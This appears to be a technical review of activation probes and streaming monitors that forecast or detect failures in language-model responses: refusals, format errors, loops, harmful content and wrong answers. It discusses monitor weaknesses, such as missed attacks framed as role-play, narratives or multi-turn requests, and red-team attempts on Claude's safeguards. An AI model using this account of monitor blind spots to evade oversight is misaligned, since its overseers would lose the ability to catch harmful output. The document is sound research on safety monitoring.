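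Ashok and May claim a "provable guarantee on the estimation error", but the usual conformal guarantee applies to sets of possible outcomes rather than to single forecasts. The standard method gives a set for each new case, and the set contains the true outcome at least, say, 90% of the time. This holds if the new cases are *exchangeable* with the calibration cases, which roughly means that both come from the same mix. The 90% applies to all cases together, including those where the set has more than one outcome, so the single forecasts that the system accepts may be right less than 90% of the time. A probe that couldn't tell refusals from answers could meet the guarantee by listing both every time.

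The rule in step 3 does target the accuracy of accepted forecasts, but it chooses the threshold using the same data it uses to measure that accuracy, which tends to make the measured accuracy slightly too high. In one test, only 84% of accepted forecasts were correct. The 90% is better understood as a target, and even then it depends on new prompts resembling the calibration prompts. Ordinary users may ask about other things, and attackers choose unusual prompts on purpose.

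### What the calibrated probes could forecast

Ashok and May first used the forecasts to save computation. When the probe was confident, the system returned its predicted answer without having the model write an explanation. Across 27 datasets, which covered multiple-choice questions, sentiment, news topics, toxicity and fact-checking, this reduced inference computation by 65% on average and by at least 4.7%. Accuracy rose by about half a percentage point on average and never fell by more than 1.4 points.

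Accuracy could rise because the probe tended to mispredict the model's answer on questions the model was going to get wrong. Each question had only two options, so when the probe failed to predict a wrong answer, it predicted the right one.

The savings are large, but they are measured only against a model that writes out its full explanation. A model that answered immediately might save as much, and so might a text classifier trained on the same examples (up to 50,000 per dataset). This seems especially likely for tasks such as deciding whether a film review is positive.

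For the multiple-choice and sentiment tasks, when the researchers trained and calibrated the probes on other datasets of the same kind, the average saving rose to 81%, but accuracy fell by an average of 2.3 points. The higher saving means the system accepted more forecasts, so the probes may have been overconfident on unfamiliar data.

The early warnings are closer to what a safety monitor would need. To test forecasts of refusals, the researchers told the model to reason about each question and decline unanswerable ones, or to refuse malicious requests. The probe was confident on just over 15% of the questions in a dataset called KnownUnknown, 44% in SelfAware, and 83% of the requests in WildJailbreak, which mixes malicious and benign prompts. Over 90% of these confident forecasts were right. WildJailbreak may be easy because a probe can do well by recognising malicious requests, which a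 text classifier might also do.

Format errors were harder to forecast. The model had to answer in exactly three bullet points or in JSON (a structured data format) with specified fields. For JSON, the probe was confident on a little over 8% of cases in two datasets and deferred on every case in the third. Accuracy also fell to 84% for JSON.

Low confidence was even harder to forecast. The researchers measured it in two ways: they asked the model whether it was confident or unsure, and they calculated how probable its answer tokens were, keeping only the top and bottom quarters. The probes typically made a forecast in about 4% of cases. Probes that make so few forecasts can be accurate and still miss nearly every bad response.

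The 90% target also works poorly when bad responses are rare, because it applies to forecasts of good and bad responses together. If 95% of responses follow the required format, a probe that always predicts success is right 95% of the time but never raises an alarm. An early-warning system would need a separate target for its alarms.

Forecasts were slightly less accurate when the model wrote more (the correlation between accuracy and output length was −0.06). The explanations in these tasks are fairly short, so this result is weak evidence about models that reason for thousands of tokens.

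### Forecasting harm from the first token

ForeSight predicts whether the complete response will be harmful, using hidden states from just after the model has written its first token. Wang and colleagues assumed that the relevant information is spread thinly over many numbers, or *neurons*, in these states. They extract it in four steps:

1. For each layer, they train a linear classifier to predict harm, with a penalty that pushes many of its weights to zero.
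2. They rank the neurons by how strongly each one shifts the classifier towards "harmful" or "harmless", and keep the highest-ranked ones that together account for 35% of the total.
3. They group neurons whose values vary in similar ways across the training prompts, and replace each group with its average.
4. They give more weight to layers whose classifiers did well on validation data, combine the averages from all layers, and train a small neural network on them. It classifies a response as harmful if the estimated probability is at least 0.5.

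On HarmEval with Llama, these steps reduced 92,160 numbers to 648. The table shows the F1 scores on five benchmarks and how many of the responses were harmful.

| Benchmark | Llama-3.1-8B, harmful responses | Llama-3.1-8B, F1 | Qwen3-8B, harmful responses | Qwen3-8B, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmEval | 159 of 428 | 0.79 | 9 of 467 | 0.83 |
| S-Eval | 239 of 792 | 0.74 | 52 of 882 | 0.72 |
| CatQA | 256 of 408 | 0.64 | 9 of 513 | 0.75 |
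| ToxicChat | 161 of 495 | 0.79 | 42 of 616 | 0.81 |
| WildJailbreak | 153 of 506 | 0.70 | 115 of 544 | 0.72 |

The counts include only responses on which all three judges agreed, which excludes about a quarter of Llama's responses and 13% of Qwen3's. This makes the labels more reliable but leaves out the borderline cases, which a deployed monitor would have to handle. For those cases, the correlation between ForeSight's score and the number of judges who found harm averaged only 0.34.

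Wang and colleagues report that ForeSight has the best F1 in nine of the ten comparisons, but some of these scores depend on very few harmful responses. On HarmEval with Qwen3, the accuracy of 98.94% is 93 correct forecasts out of 94. Judging from the published scores, the test set seems to have contained only one harmful response, which ForeSight caught, and ForeSight also flagged one harmless response. Its F1 for harmful responses would then be 0.67, and the reported 0.83 matches the average of this and the F1 for harmless ones.

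The same arithmetic suggests that the scores for Latent Guard, a competing method that also reads first-token hidden states, cover only the harmful class. If so, the published comparison exaggerates ForeSight's lead on Qwen3. For harmful responses alone, ForeSight would score 0.67 to Latent Guard's 0.50 on HarmEval and 0.70 to 0.63 on ToxicChat, and both would score 0.56 on WildJailbreak. ForeSight is probably somewhat better, but not by the 16 to 33 points published for these three benchmarks.

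The scores also fell when the researchers trained ForeSight on one benchmark and tested it on the other four. Average F1 across the five choices of training benchmark dropped from 0.73 to 0.52 for Llama and from 0.77 to 0.63 for Qwen3. If these scores are also averages over both classes, random guessing would give up to 0.5, so ForeSight seems to do little better than chance for Llama on new benchmarks. The other trained detectors did even worse.

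It is harder to tell how much the hidden states improve the forecast over the visible text alone. Wang and colleagues report that they gave five language models the prompt and the first ten tokens of each response and asked them to predict harm, but the instructions they print mention only the start of the response. These models were not trained on the task. RoBERTa, the only text classifier that was, received ten tokens of the response without the prompt. A text classifier trained on the prompt and the first token would be a better baseline.

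The comparison with MULI, another trained detector, is more informative. MULI uses the probabilities the model gives to possible early tokens, so it can detect when the model is about to open with a typical refusal. ForeSight outscored MULI in all ten comparisons, which suggests that the hidden states contain information beyond the likely opening words.

ForeSight still sometimes confuses harmful prompts with harmful responses. It raised some false alarms on sensitive prompts that the model answered safely or evasively. It also missed harmful responses to prompts framed as role-play or as a hypothetical, and harmful content surrounded by warnings and disclaimers. These misses are more worrying than random errors would be because attackers can easily produce such framings.

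### Can a probe foresee a wrong answer?

Ashok and May also tried to predict whether the model would answer a multiple-choice question incorrectly, but their probes did little better than guessing. They suggest that a probe can't detect an error if the model lacks the knowledge to recognise it. However, Dong and colleagues did better than chance at predicting correctness on medical and science questions from MedMCQA and ARC, two sources that Ashok and May also used.

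The number of options may explain part of the difference. Ashok and May kept only two per question, so a model that guesses is still right half of the time. Suppose it answers 60 of 100 questions correctly without guessing and guesses on the other 40, getting 20 of them wrong. A probe that perfectly separated the guesses from the other answers would forecast errors with an AUROC of 0.875, because it couldn't tell right guesses from wrong ones. Guessing therefore makes errors harder to forecast, but a good forecast would still be better than chance.

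Later studies avoid most lucky guesses by using open-ended questions, maths problems and code. *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) tested six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, mostly on factual questions. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) studied maths and code. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) had Qwen3-4B attempt 444 programming tasks and ran its code against tests. The next table compares their probes, which all read the model's activations at the end of the prompt, with predictors that use only the prompt's text.

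| Study | Task and model | Probe, AUROC | Text of the prompt, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues | Trivia, six models | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 |
| Lugoloobi and colleagues | Maths, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| Lugoloobi and colleagues | Code, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Di Cicco | Code, Qwen3-4B | 0.88 | 0.66 (length only) |

All of the probes are well above chance, so correctness can be forecast, at least for these kinds of task. It is less clear whether this requires hidden states. On trivia, a classifier that used a numerical summary of the question's text beat the probe for five of the six models. For code, Lugoloobi and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.84 from word frequencies alone. When Di Cicco removed the linear effect of prompt length from the hidden states, his probe's AUROC fell only to 0.84, but he didn't compare the probe with a classifier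 that uses the words of the task. His tasks ranged from easy to hard, and their wording may reveal much of that variation.

Hidden states helped more when the test questions differed in kind from the training questions. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues subtracted the average hidden state before wrong answers from the average before right ones, and scored each new question by its hidden state's position along the resulting direction. They fitted this direction to trivia questions and applied it to questions about cities, birth years, Olympic medals and simple sums. It beat the text classifier in 23 of 24 comparisons. For cities, its AUROC was between 0.73 and 0.88.

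The same direction scored between 0.50 and 0.60 on the maths problems in GSM8K, so it failed to transfer. That doesn't mean maths errors are unpredictable, because probes trained on GSM8K itself did reasonably well. Lugoloobi and colleagues also trained their maths probes on maths problems. A developer would probably need separate probes for different kinds of task.

The amount of training data may also matter. Roy and colleagues used only 500 trivia questions and got an AUROC of 0.63 for Qwen2.5-7B before the answer began, while Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used tens of thousands of questions and got 0.76 for the same model. The two studies also used different prompts and types of probe, so the amount of data may not be the only reason for the difference.

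These forecasts mostly estimate how hard a question is. When a model samples its answers, a probe at the end of the prompt can at best estimate the chance of success, and it may rely on crude clues to do so. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) warns that a probe may learn to predict errors whenever a question concerns a certain subject, such as a person's field of work, or to predict success whenever the question offers only two choices.

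To predict more than a question's difficulty, a probe has to read part of the response. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* tests such a probe on pairs of answers to the same logic question, one correct and one incorrect. After 48 tokens of reasoning, before either answer contained a conclusion, the probe scored the correct one higher in 74% of 73 pairs. This is evidence that the probe detects something about the particular attempt, but it comes from one small model and one kind of puzzle. Here too, a fine-tuned language model that read only the text did about as well.

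A problem's difficulty for people also differs from its difficulty for the model. Lugoloobi and colleagues used about 4,000 competition maths problems with difficulty ratings based on students' results. Their probes' predictions correlated with the human ratings at 0.83 to 0.87, but with the models' success rates at only 0.40 to 0.64. Hidden states seem to encode how hard people find a problem more clearly than whether the model will solve it.

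This gap may grow as models reason for longer. Lugoloobi and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, on maths at low, medium and high reasoning settings. Accuracy rose from 86.6% at the low setting to 92.0% at the high one, while the linear probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.70 and then 0.64. A small neural network reached 0.76 at the high setting, so some of the information was still present but harder for a linear probe to extract. But the same kind of network did much worse than the linear probe at predicting success rates. These scores also give equal weight to three datasets, one of which has only 30 problems. Still, we would expect AUROC to fall if the outcome depends more on reasoning that hasn't happened yet.

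The evidence favours Dong and colleagues on the narrow question of whether correctness is predictable above chance. None of the later studies repeats Ashok and May's two-option experiment, so the reason for their negative result remains uncertain. The later studies also don't show that models represent their own mistakes in advance, since question difficulty could account for most of what the probes predict.

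### Rare failures and false alarms

False alarms crowd out real ones even more as bad responses become rarer. Suppose that only 5 of every 1,000 responses are bad, and that a monitor again catches 80% of them with a false-alarm rate of 5%. It catches 4 bad responses, but it also flags 5% of the 995 good ones, or about 50. Only about 4 of its 54 alarms are right. In general, if b is the share of bad responses, r the recall and f the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are right is

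precision = r·b / (r·b + f·(1 − b))

Here this gives 0.004 / (0.004 + 0.04975), or about 7%.

This problem is easy to miss on benchmarks because they contain a much higher proportion of bad responses than ordinary traffic would. In the HarmEval data for Llama, 37% of the responses were harmful. On that data, 90% of the same monitor's alarms would be correct, with the same recall and false-alarm rate. If a threshold were set to make 90% of alarms correct on such data, far fewer would be correct in deployment.

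If the operator blocks every flagged response, about 50 people get no answer to a legitimate request for every 4 bad responses prevented. That might be acceptable if the bad responses could cause a catastrophe, but hardly if they are wrong answers or rude remarks. For half of the alarms to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.4% at the same recall. Showing that a monitor meets this standard takes thousands of harmless test cases. ForeSight apparently raised one false alarm on 93 harmless responses, a rate of 1.1%, but with so few cases the true rate could be almost 6%.

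The same alarms are much more useful for deciding which responses to examine more closely. A reviewer would read 54 responses instead of 1,000 and still see 4 of the 5 bad ones. The reviewer could be a slower model that reads the finished responses. If it caught 90% of the bad ones and wrongly flagged 2% of the good ones, it would block between 4 and 5 responses, of which nearly 4 would be bad. This assumes that the second check is as accurate on flagged responses as on others, which is optimistic because a sensitive prompt that misleads the probe may also mislead the reviewer.

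A false alarm does even less harm if the system responds by switching to a stronger model. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained a probe for each of five model configurations and sent each maths problem to the configuration with the best balance of predicted success and cost. On one benchmark, this matched the accuracy of the most expensive configuration at about 70% lower cost. A wrong forecast in this setup usually wastes some computation or leads to an avoidable error, but nobody is refused an answer.

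A system could also try a different opening. Wang and colleagues took 25 prompts to which Llama had given harmful responses, and drew new first tokens when ForeSight predicted a high risk. They found a low-risk opening for 21 of the prompts, and 17 of the final responses were safe. But they didn't report how many would have been safe if they had drawn a new first token at random, so it isn't clear how much the forecast contributed.

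## Warning before a failure begins during generation

A monitor that reads hidden states only at the end of the prompt must predict a failure before the model has sampled any tokens. Reading them throughout generation provides more evidence, but the monitor may not detect a failure until it has begun. For example, a model working on a maths problem sometimes repeats the same few sentences until it reaches its token limit. An alarm at the limit comes too late to save computation or improve the answer.

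Marco De Negri and colleagues, in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, distinguish three tasks that such a monitor can perform:

- *Response classification*: decide whether a finished response contains a failure.
- *Failure detection*: raise an alarm while the failure is under way.
- *Early warning*: raise an alarm before the onset, the first token of the failure.

Researchers often propose a monitor for early warning but score it on response classification, which can be misleading.

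### Three monitors with the same AUROC

Suppose a response starts to loop at token 600. Three monitors score it as the model writes, and each raises an alarm when its score passes 0.5.

| Token | Event |
|---|---|
| 400 | Monitor A raises its first alarm |
| 600 | The loop begins, and monitor B raises its first alarm |
| 900 | Monitor C raises its first alarm |
| 1,000 | The response reaches the token limit |

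Suppose also that each monitor's score peaks at 0.9 somewhere in every looping response and never passes 0.3 in a healthy one. Researchers usually calculate AUROC from the highest score in each response, so all three monitors have an AUROC of 1. But only monitor A leaves time to act before the loop begins, and by the time monitor C fires, the model has written 300 useless tokens.

De Negri and colleagues showed the same effect with a real probe. When they kept only the highest token score in each response and set the others to the minimum, the AUROC stayed at 0.9991, but the share of first alarms that came before the onset fell from 43% to 2%. When they instead shuffled the scores within each response, the AUROC was also unchanged, but the share rose to 96%.

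### How PREWARN scores an alarm

Their evaluation method, PREWARN, requires responses with an annotated onset and a limit on one kind of error. For loops, they limit false alarms. The *false-alarm budget* β is the largest acceptable share of healthy responses that raise an alarm. The method has three steps:

1. On validation data, find the lowest threshold at which the number of healthy responses with at least one alarm is no more than β × (all healthy responses).
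2. Keep that threshold fixed, run the monitor on the test responses and record the first alarm in each.
3. Compare the alarms with the onset.

If the false-alarm limit is 5%, the monitor may raise an alarm on at most 50 of 1,000 validation responses that contain no failure. The limit applies to whole responses rather than individual tokens because a monitor that checks every token of a long response has thousands of chances to raise a false alarm, and a single alarm can interrupt the response.

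Four of the measures matter most here:

- The *detection rate* is the share of failing responses that raise an alarm at any point.
- The *early-warning rate* is the share of these detected failures in which the first alarm precedes the onset.
- The *lead* is the median position of the first alarm relative to the onset. A lead of −100 means 100 tokens before it.
- *Warning coverage* is the share of flagged tokens among the 256 just before the onset.

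None of these measures is enough alone. A monitor that detects only one failure in a hundred, but detects it early, has an early-warning rate of 100%. A monitor that flags tokens everywhere has high warning coverage without reacting to the approaching failure. PREWARN therefore also measures how much the monitor flags before the 256-token window, and compares the monitor's early-warning rate with the rate from random alarms under the same budget.

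### Loops in three models

For each of 3,630 prompts, De Negri and colleagues sampled ten responses from Apertus-8B (an open Swiss model), Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, with a limit of 4,096 tokens per response. Between 3% and 9% of the responses in the main test set looped. Claude Sonnet 5 marked where each loop began, and human reviewers checked every test response that had reached the limit.

They trained linear probes to warn early by teaching them to give a high score from 256 tokens before a failure begins. They also trained *adapted* probes, which add small trainable weights to the model's layers below the probe. The model that writes the response must stay unchanged, so an adapted probe, unlike an ordinary one, needs a modified copy of those layers to process the text a second time.

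A length-only baseline raised an alarm at the last token of any response that reached the length limit. Every loop runs to the limit and few healthy responses do, so the baseline's AUROC was at least 0.9988 in all three models. In Llama and Mistral, it had the highest AUROC of any monitor. But it never gave an early warning, and its median alarm came about 3,000 tokens or more after the loop began.

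The next table shows the probes' results with a budget of 5%. Each adapted probe reads the layer that did best on validation data.

| Model | Early, random alarms | Early, probe | Lead, probe | Early, adapted probe | Lead, adapted probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | 25% | 66% | −172 | 72% | −232 |
| Llama | 34% | 59% | −137 | 58% | −182 |
| Mistral | 17% | 26% | +108 | 39% | +44 |

In Apertus and Llama, the probes fire before most loops begin, with a median lead of 137 to 232 tokens, or roughly a paragraph or two. This leaves enough time to stop the model or start again. In Mistral, the probes detect 99% of loops, but usually after the loops have begun.

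A probe chosen by AUROC can therefore warn poorly. Among 27 probes for Apertus, AUROC on validation data correlated only weakly with warning coverage on test data (rank correlation 0.33). Warning coverage on validation data was a much better predictor of test coverage (0.94).

Raising warning coverage may add few early warnings. In Apertus, with the layer held fixed, adaptation raised coverage from 19% to 52% but the early-warning rate only from 66% to 70%. Many of the extra flags came in responses that already had an early alarm. For an operator who needs just one alarm per response, the second pass is probably not worth running on familiar prompts.

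Six simpler monitors that need no training, including the length rule and measures of repetition, did little or no better than random alarms. The researchers did not compare the probes with a trained text classifier, so the results don't show how much of the warning requires hidden states.

The probes' warnings may also partly reflect how long the response has run. In Apertus and Llama, loops usually begin after a healthy response would have ended, and De Negri and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may be picking up on this. A useful baseline would raise an alarm at a fixed token count that only 5% of healthy responses reach. Their length rule can't serve as this baseline because it raises an alarm only when the response reaches the length limit.

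This might also help explain the late alarms in Mistral. The length rule's lead suggests that the median loop begins at about token 410 in Mistral, compared with 820 in Apertus and 1,140 in Llama. A probe for Mistral therefore has less text available before the loop begins, and an unusual length is less likely to reveal the loop.

### Stricter budgets and unfamiliar prompts

The early warnings depend on a fairly generous false-alarm budget. When the researchers lowered it to 1%, the median alarm came after the failure had begun in all three models, and the unadapted probes' early-warning rates fell to 43%, 18% and 8%. But at a 5% budget, the Apertus probe raises more false alarms than true ones, because only about 3% of responses loop. In Llama, about 8% of responses loop, and roughly three in five alarms are genuine.

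The researchers also tested the probes on programming contests and medical reasoning, two kinds of prompt they had left out of training. The unadapted probes still detected nearly every loop, but their early-warning rates fell to 46% in Apertus, 20% in Llama and 12% in Mistral. The adapted probes did better. The one at the best layer in Apertus warned before all 24 loops, but results in Mistral varied greatly between training runs.

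The unadapted probes may still detect the signal despite the drop. On the new prompts, they raised false alarms on only about 0.3% of healthy responses, far below the 5% budget, so the threshold was stricter than intended. Their early-warning rates were similar to their rates on familiar prompts with the 1% budget. Lowering the threshold for each new kind of prompt might recover many of the early warnings. This would be easy to try, because setting the threshold requires only healthy responses.

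### From loops to harmful content

De Negri and colleagues leave harmful content to future work. PREWARN should apply to it too, as should the lesson that AUROC doesn't show when a monitor fires. The lead of 137 to 232 tokens will probably differ, because it depends on how loops develop and where annotators mark the onset.

Even for loops, the reviewers moved the onset in 8% to 26% of the cases where they agreed with Claude that the response had looped. The onset of harm is harder to place. A dangerous set of instructions may open with a harmless list of equipment, and one annotator might mark the onset at the list while another marks it at the first dangerous step. If these are 150 tokens apart, a typical early warning could count as a late detection under the earlier onset.

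In some ways, harmful responses should be easier to anticipate than loops. A harmful request is evidence that the response will be harmful, whereas a maths problem that will cause a loop may look like any other. But people who want harmful content have a reason to disguise their requests, and hardly anyone tries to hide a loop from a monitor. The consequences of errors also differ. If missing a harmful response is worse than interrupting a harmless one, the operator could use PREWARN to limit the share of failures it misses instead of false alarms.

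### A monitor for harmful dialogue

*AERIC* (2026) describes a monitor of the same name for conversations in which the harm is implicit, such as a polite reply that encourages self-harm. It reads the hidden state eight layers from the end of Qwen3-8B or Gemma-4-E4B. For each token t, it calculates three linear scores:

- f_t estimates whether harmful text is about to begin. Its training labels are positive for tokens within a fixed distance before an annotated onset.
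- c_t estimates whether the reply is supportive, cautious or calming. This should prevent alarms on emotional but safe replies.
- r_t estimates whether the hidden state has moved away from that of the prompt in a direction typical of unsafe replies. The researchers trained it on safe and unsafe replies to the same prompts.

The monitor combines the scores and smooths the result over time:

g_t = f_t − α·c_t + γ·r_t

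m_t = 0.3·g_t + 0.7·m_(t−1)

Here α and γ are fixed weights, and m_t triggers an alarm when it reaches a threshold. The three scores use only 387 trained parameters in total. The baselines are three separate language models trained to judge safety. Qwen3Guard-Stream reads each token as it arrives, while WildGuard and ShieldGemma normally judge finished responses. The table shows AUROC on two datasets of implicit harm.

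| Monitor | DiaSafety | Harmful Advice |
|---|---|---|
| AERIC with Qwen3-8B | 0.714 | 0.858 |
| AERIC with Gemma-4-E4B | 0.718 | 0.829 |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream-4B | 0.683 | 0.822 |
| WildGuard-7B | 0.686 | 0.678 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 0.490 | 0.371 |

AERIC does best on both, although its 95% intervals overlap with those of Qwen3Guard-Stream. However, these figures use the smoothed score at the end of the reply. With the weights above, the last ten tokens account for about 97% of that score, so the table measures response classification. On Harmful Advice, the forecasting score f_t alone reached an AUROC of 0.687, and adding c_t raised this to 0.843, so much of the performance comes from recognising safe replies.

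A second experiment tested whether alarms come before the user sees the text. The researchers gave both models harmful requests from HarmBench and SocialHarmBench and counted how often each monitor fired within the first 64 tokens. With Qwen3-8B, AERIC fired on 64% of HarmBench requests and 68% of SocialHarmBench requests, while Qwen3Guard-Stream fired on 11% and 7%. Stopping at AERIC's first alarm would have withheld an average of 24 to 42 tokens per request, depending on the model and benchmark.

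The alarms withhold tokens before anyone sees them, but those tokens may not have been harmful. The experiment counts an alarm on a harmful request as a success even if the model was refusing the request. Qwen3-8B seldom gave harmful responses when Wang and colleagues tested it on harmful prompts. If it behaved similarly here, many of AERIC's alarms cut off refusals, and Qwen3Guard-Stream's lower alarm rates may be closer to correct.

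This comparison is also uneven because AERIC's threshold allowed alarms on up to 10% of safe examples in its calibration data, while the other monitors used their default settings. With Qwen3-8B, about nine in ten of AERIC's HarmBench alarms came within the first eight tokens, which suggests that it was reacting mainly to the request. AERIC was trained to forecast harm, but its main results don't compare when its alarms came with when the harm began, so they don't show that it gives early warnings in PREWARN's sense.

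AERIC's low overhead is better established. It increased response time by 2.3%, compared with 79% for Qwen3Guard-Stream and more than 150% for the other two, which had to reprocess the growing response every eight tokens.

### Following a probe through a chain of thought

Reasoning models give a monitor more time because they may write thousands of tokens of reasoning (a *chain of thought*) before they answer. In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) predicted whether the final answer would be harmful by running a probe at every token of the prompt and the reasoning, which produces a sequence of scores they call a *probe trajectory*. They tested seven models with 4 to 32 billion parameters.

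A probe that reads only the current token gives an erratic trajectory, with scores that change by 0.26 on average from one token to the next. The researchers therefore had the probe turn each hidden state into a vector z and keep the highest value so far in each of its entries:

z̄_t = max(z_1, z_2, …, z_t)

The probe then bases its score on z̄_t. On WildGuardTest, a set of harmful and harmless prompts, it achieved an average AUROC of 0.925, compared with 0.720 for a probe that read only the last token.

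It is less clear that the probes detect what the model intends to do. The researchers trained some probes on existing texts labelled for harmful content, placing each text in a template that asked the model whether the text was harmful. These probes did nearly as well as those trained on the models' own later behaviour. Probes that only recognise harmful material in the prompt and reasoning would give the same result, since such material often leads to a harmful answer.

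Three language models that judged the written reasoning had AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.88. But they weren't trained for the task and saw only the reasoning, while the probes also had the prompt's hidden states.

A better test is whether the probes catch cases where the reasoning looks safe but the answer is harmful. These made up 3% to 12% of samples, depending on the model and dataset. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the probes caught about 40% of them. This is useful because someone reading the reasoning would probably miss most of these cases. However, the labels come from another classifier, so some of the cases may be labelling errors.

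Chrabąszcz and colleagues also trained a second classifier on features of the trajectory's shape, such as its trend, its fluctuations and where it settles. In the 34 of 112 tests where the original probe scored below 0.70, this raised AUROC by 0.217 on average. It added little where the probe already worked well.

Some of the improvement is less impressive than it looks because a few of the original probes ranked responses in the wrong order. On the Aegis dataset, the original probe for Gemma-4-12B had an AUROC of 0.31, so reversing its scores would have given 0.69. The trajectory classifier still reached 0.80 when trained on another dataset and 0.93 when trained on Aegis.

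How soon a prediction becomes useful depends on the task. Predictions of harm gradually became more accurate as the probe was given more of the reasoning, while predictions of wrong answers to maths problems were close to their peak accuracy after 5% of it. The researchers suggest that unstable reasoning shows up almost immediately. But the classifier also uses the trajectory over the prompt, so it may be estimating how hard the problem is, as probes at the end of the prompt seem to do.

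These probes forecast the final answer because they make their prediction before it begins. But if the reasoning already contains dangerous instructions and the user can see it, the probes are only detecting a failure that has already begun. The study measures how much information is available at each stage, but not when a monitor with a fixed threshold would first raise an alarm.

### Probes that screen requests to Gemini

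A deployed probe needs a low false alarm rate across a wide range of inputs. Kramár and colleagues used several kinds of prompt to test monitors for detecting cyberattack requests to Gemini. The table compares a simple linear probe that averages over all tokens, the probe they chose for further tests, and Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a separate monitor.

| Input and type of error | Averaging probe | Chosen probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
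|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts, false alarms | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary long prompts, false alarms | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Harmless security questions, false alarms | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Short attack requests, missed | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Long attack requests, missed | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks spread over several messages, missed | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attacks disguised as narratives, missed | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

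The averaging probe fails on long prompts, which can contain nearly a million tokens, because a short malicious request hardly changes the average. The chosen probe instead uses the highest weighted average from any stretch of ten tokens. Taking a maximum risks false alarms because a long prompt has many chances to trigger one. One probe that used the highest single-token scores flagged 82% of ordinary long prompts. Training on long prompts also worked, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

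The chosen probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language-model monitor. The best results came from having the probe classify the clear cases and pass the uncertain ones, about 8% of prompts, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This combination had a slightly lower overall error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the uncertainty ranges for the two errors overlap.

The overall error counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, so the chosen probe can have an overall error of 2.6% while missing more than 40% of the attacks disguised as narratives. The probe uses only the request, so it doesn't predict or detect a failure in the response.

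### Probes that follow Claude's responses

Anthropic's system monitors the response as well. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes safeguards against Claude helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe monitors every exchange while Claude writes. If it flags an exchange, a second stage combines a probe with a separate language-model classifier to decide whether to block the exchange.

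To keep a single odd token from triggering an alarm, the researchers average the probe's output over the last M tokens during training:

z̄_t = (1/M) × [(w·h_t + b) + … + (w·h_(t−M+1) + b)]

The rest of the training also favours detection over forecasting. Each exchange is labelled only as harmful or harmless as a whole, but the training gives more weight to the tokens that look most harmful. The probe can therefore give a low score to a harmless opening even if the exchange later turns harmful. The loop probes instead learned to give high scores before the failure began. Anthropic's choice makes sense for a system that blocks responses, since many harmless conversations could begin the same way.

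In a trial on real traffic that did not affect users, the system flagged 0.05% of exchanges, compared with a refusal rate of 0.38% for an earlier version. It used about a fortieth as much computation as a single large classifier reading every exchange. *Exstill* (2026) reports that the system adds roughly 1% to compute and that it refused 0.05% of harmless queries during a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic.

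Cunningham and colleagues also had people attack the system for more than 1,700 hours. No attack got answers to all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. This is stronger evidence than a benchmark score that the system resists deliberate evasion. But the result is about attacks that work across many questions, and a low rate of flags on ordinary traffic doesn't show how many individual harmful responses get through.

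### When late detection is enough

According to *Exstill*, OpenAI also checks all tool-using activity in the external deployment of its Astra model for signs of misalignment, which takes significant computation. OpenAI's Safety Reasoner, a model that reasons about whether content is safe, uses smaller classifiers to select what to examine and sometimes runs separately from the response to avoid delaying it. A monitor that runs this way may raise an alarm after the user has seen the text.

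None of these deployed systems is designed to warn of a coming failure in the response. A chat product may not need such a warning, because the operator can delay showing tokens to the user. With a delay of at least 50 tokens, an alarm 50 tokens after the failure begins still keeps all the harmful text from the user. A delay of 108 tokens would hide about half of the loops that the unadapted Mistral probe detects, even though most of its alarms come late.

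However, holding tokens back makes the user wait and doesn't repair the response. If the alarm is late, the model has already written the start of the failure, which will influence what it writes next unless the system deletes it. Early warning is therefore most valuable to an operator who wants to redirect the response while all the text so far is still usable.

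## Steering a response toward chosen attributes

If a probe predicts a wrong answer, the operator can stop the response, sample another, retrieve documents or switch to a stronger model, all without changing the model's hidden states. The operator can also edit the hidden states during generation so that the model writes something different. This works only if the model uses the information that the operator changes.

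### Acting on a forecast

Sampling a new response helps only if a second attempt could turn out differently. Suppose a model always fails on half of its prompts and always succeeds on the rest. A probe that identifies the hard prompts would predict every failure, but sampling again would not fix any of them. Retrieving documents or switching models might help, because either changes the information or abilities available to answer the question.

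Suppose every attempt at every prompt succeeds half the time. A probe at the end of the prompt cannot predict which attempts will fail, although a second attempt would often fix a failure. Such forecasts of correctness seem to depend mostly on how hard the question is, so they are probably more useful for deciding when to retrieve information or which model to use than for deciding when to resample.

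To drop weak drafts, an operator needs to score the drafts themselves. In the logic experiment from *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, a probe on the model's hidden states picked the correct one of two attempts 74% of the time after 48 tokens. If attempts succeed independently half of the time, both drafts are right in 25% of cases and exactly one is right in 50%. Keeping the draft with the higher score would give a right answer in 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.74 = 62% of cases, compared with 50% for a single attempt, and would require generating only 48 extra tokens. A model that read only the text did about as well, so the operator might not need hidden states for this.

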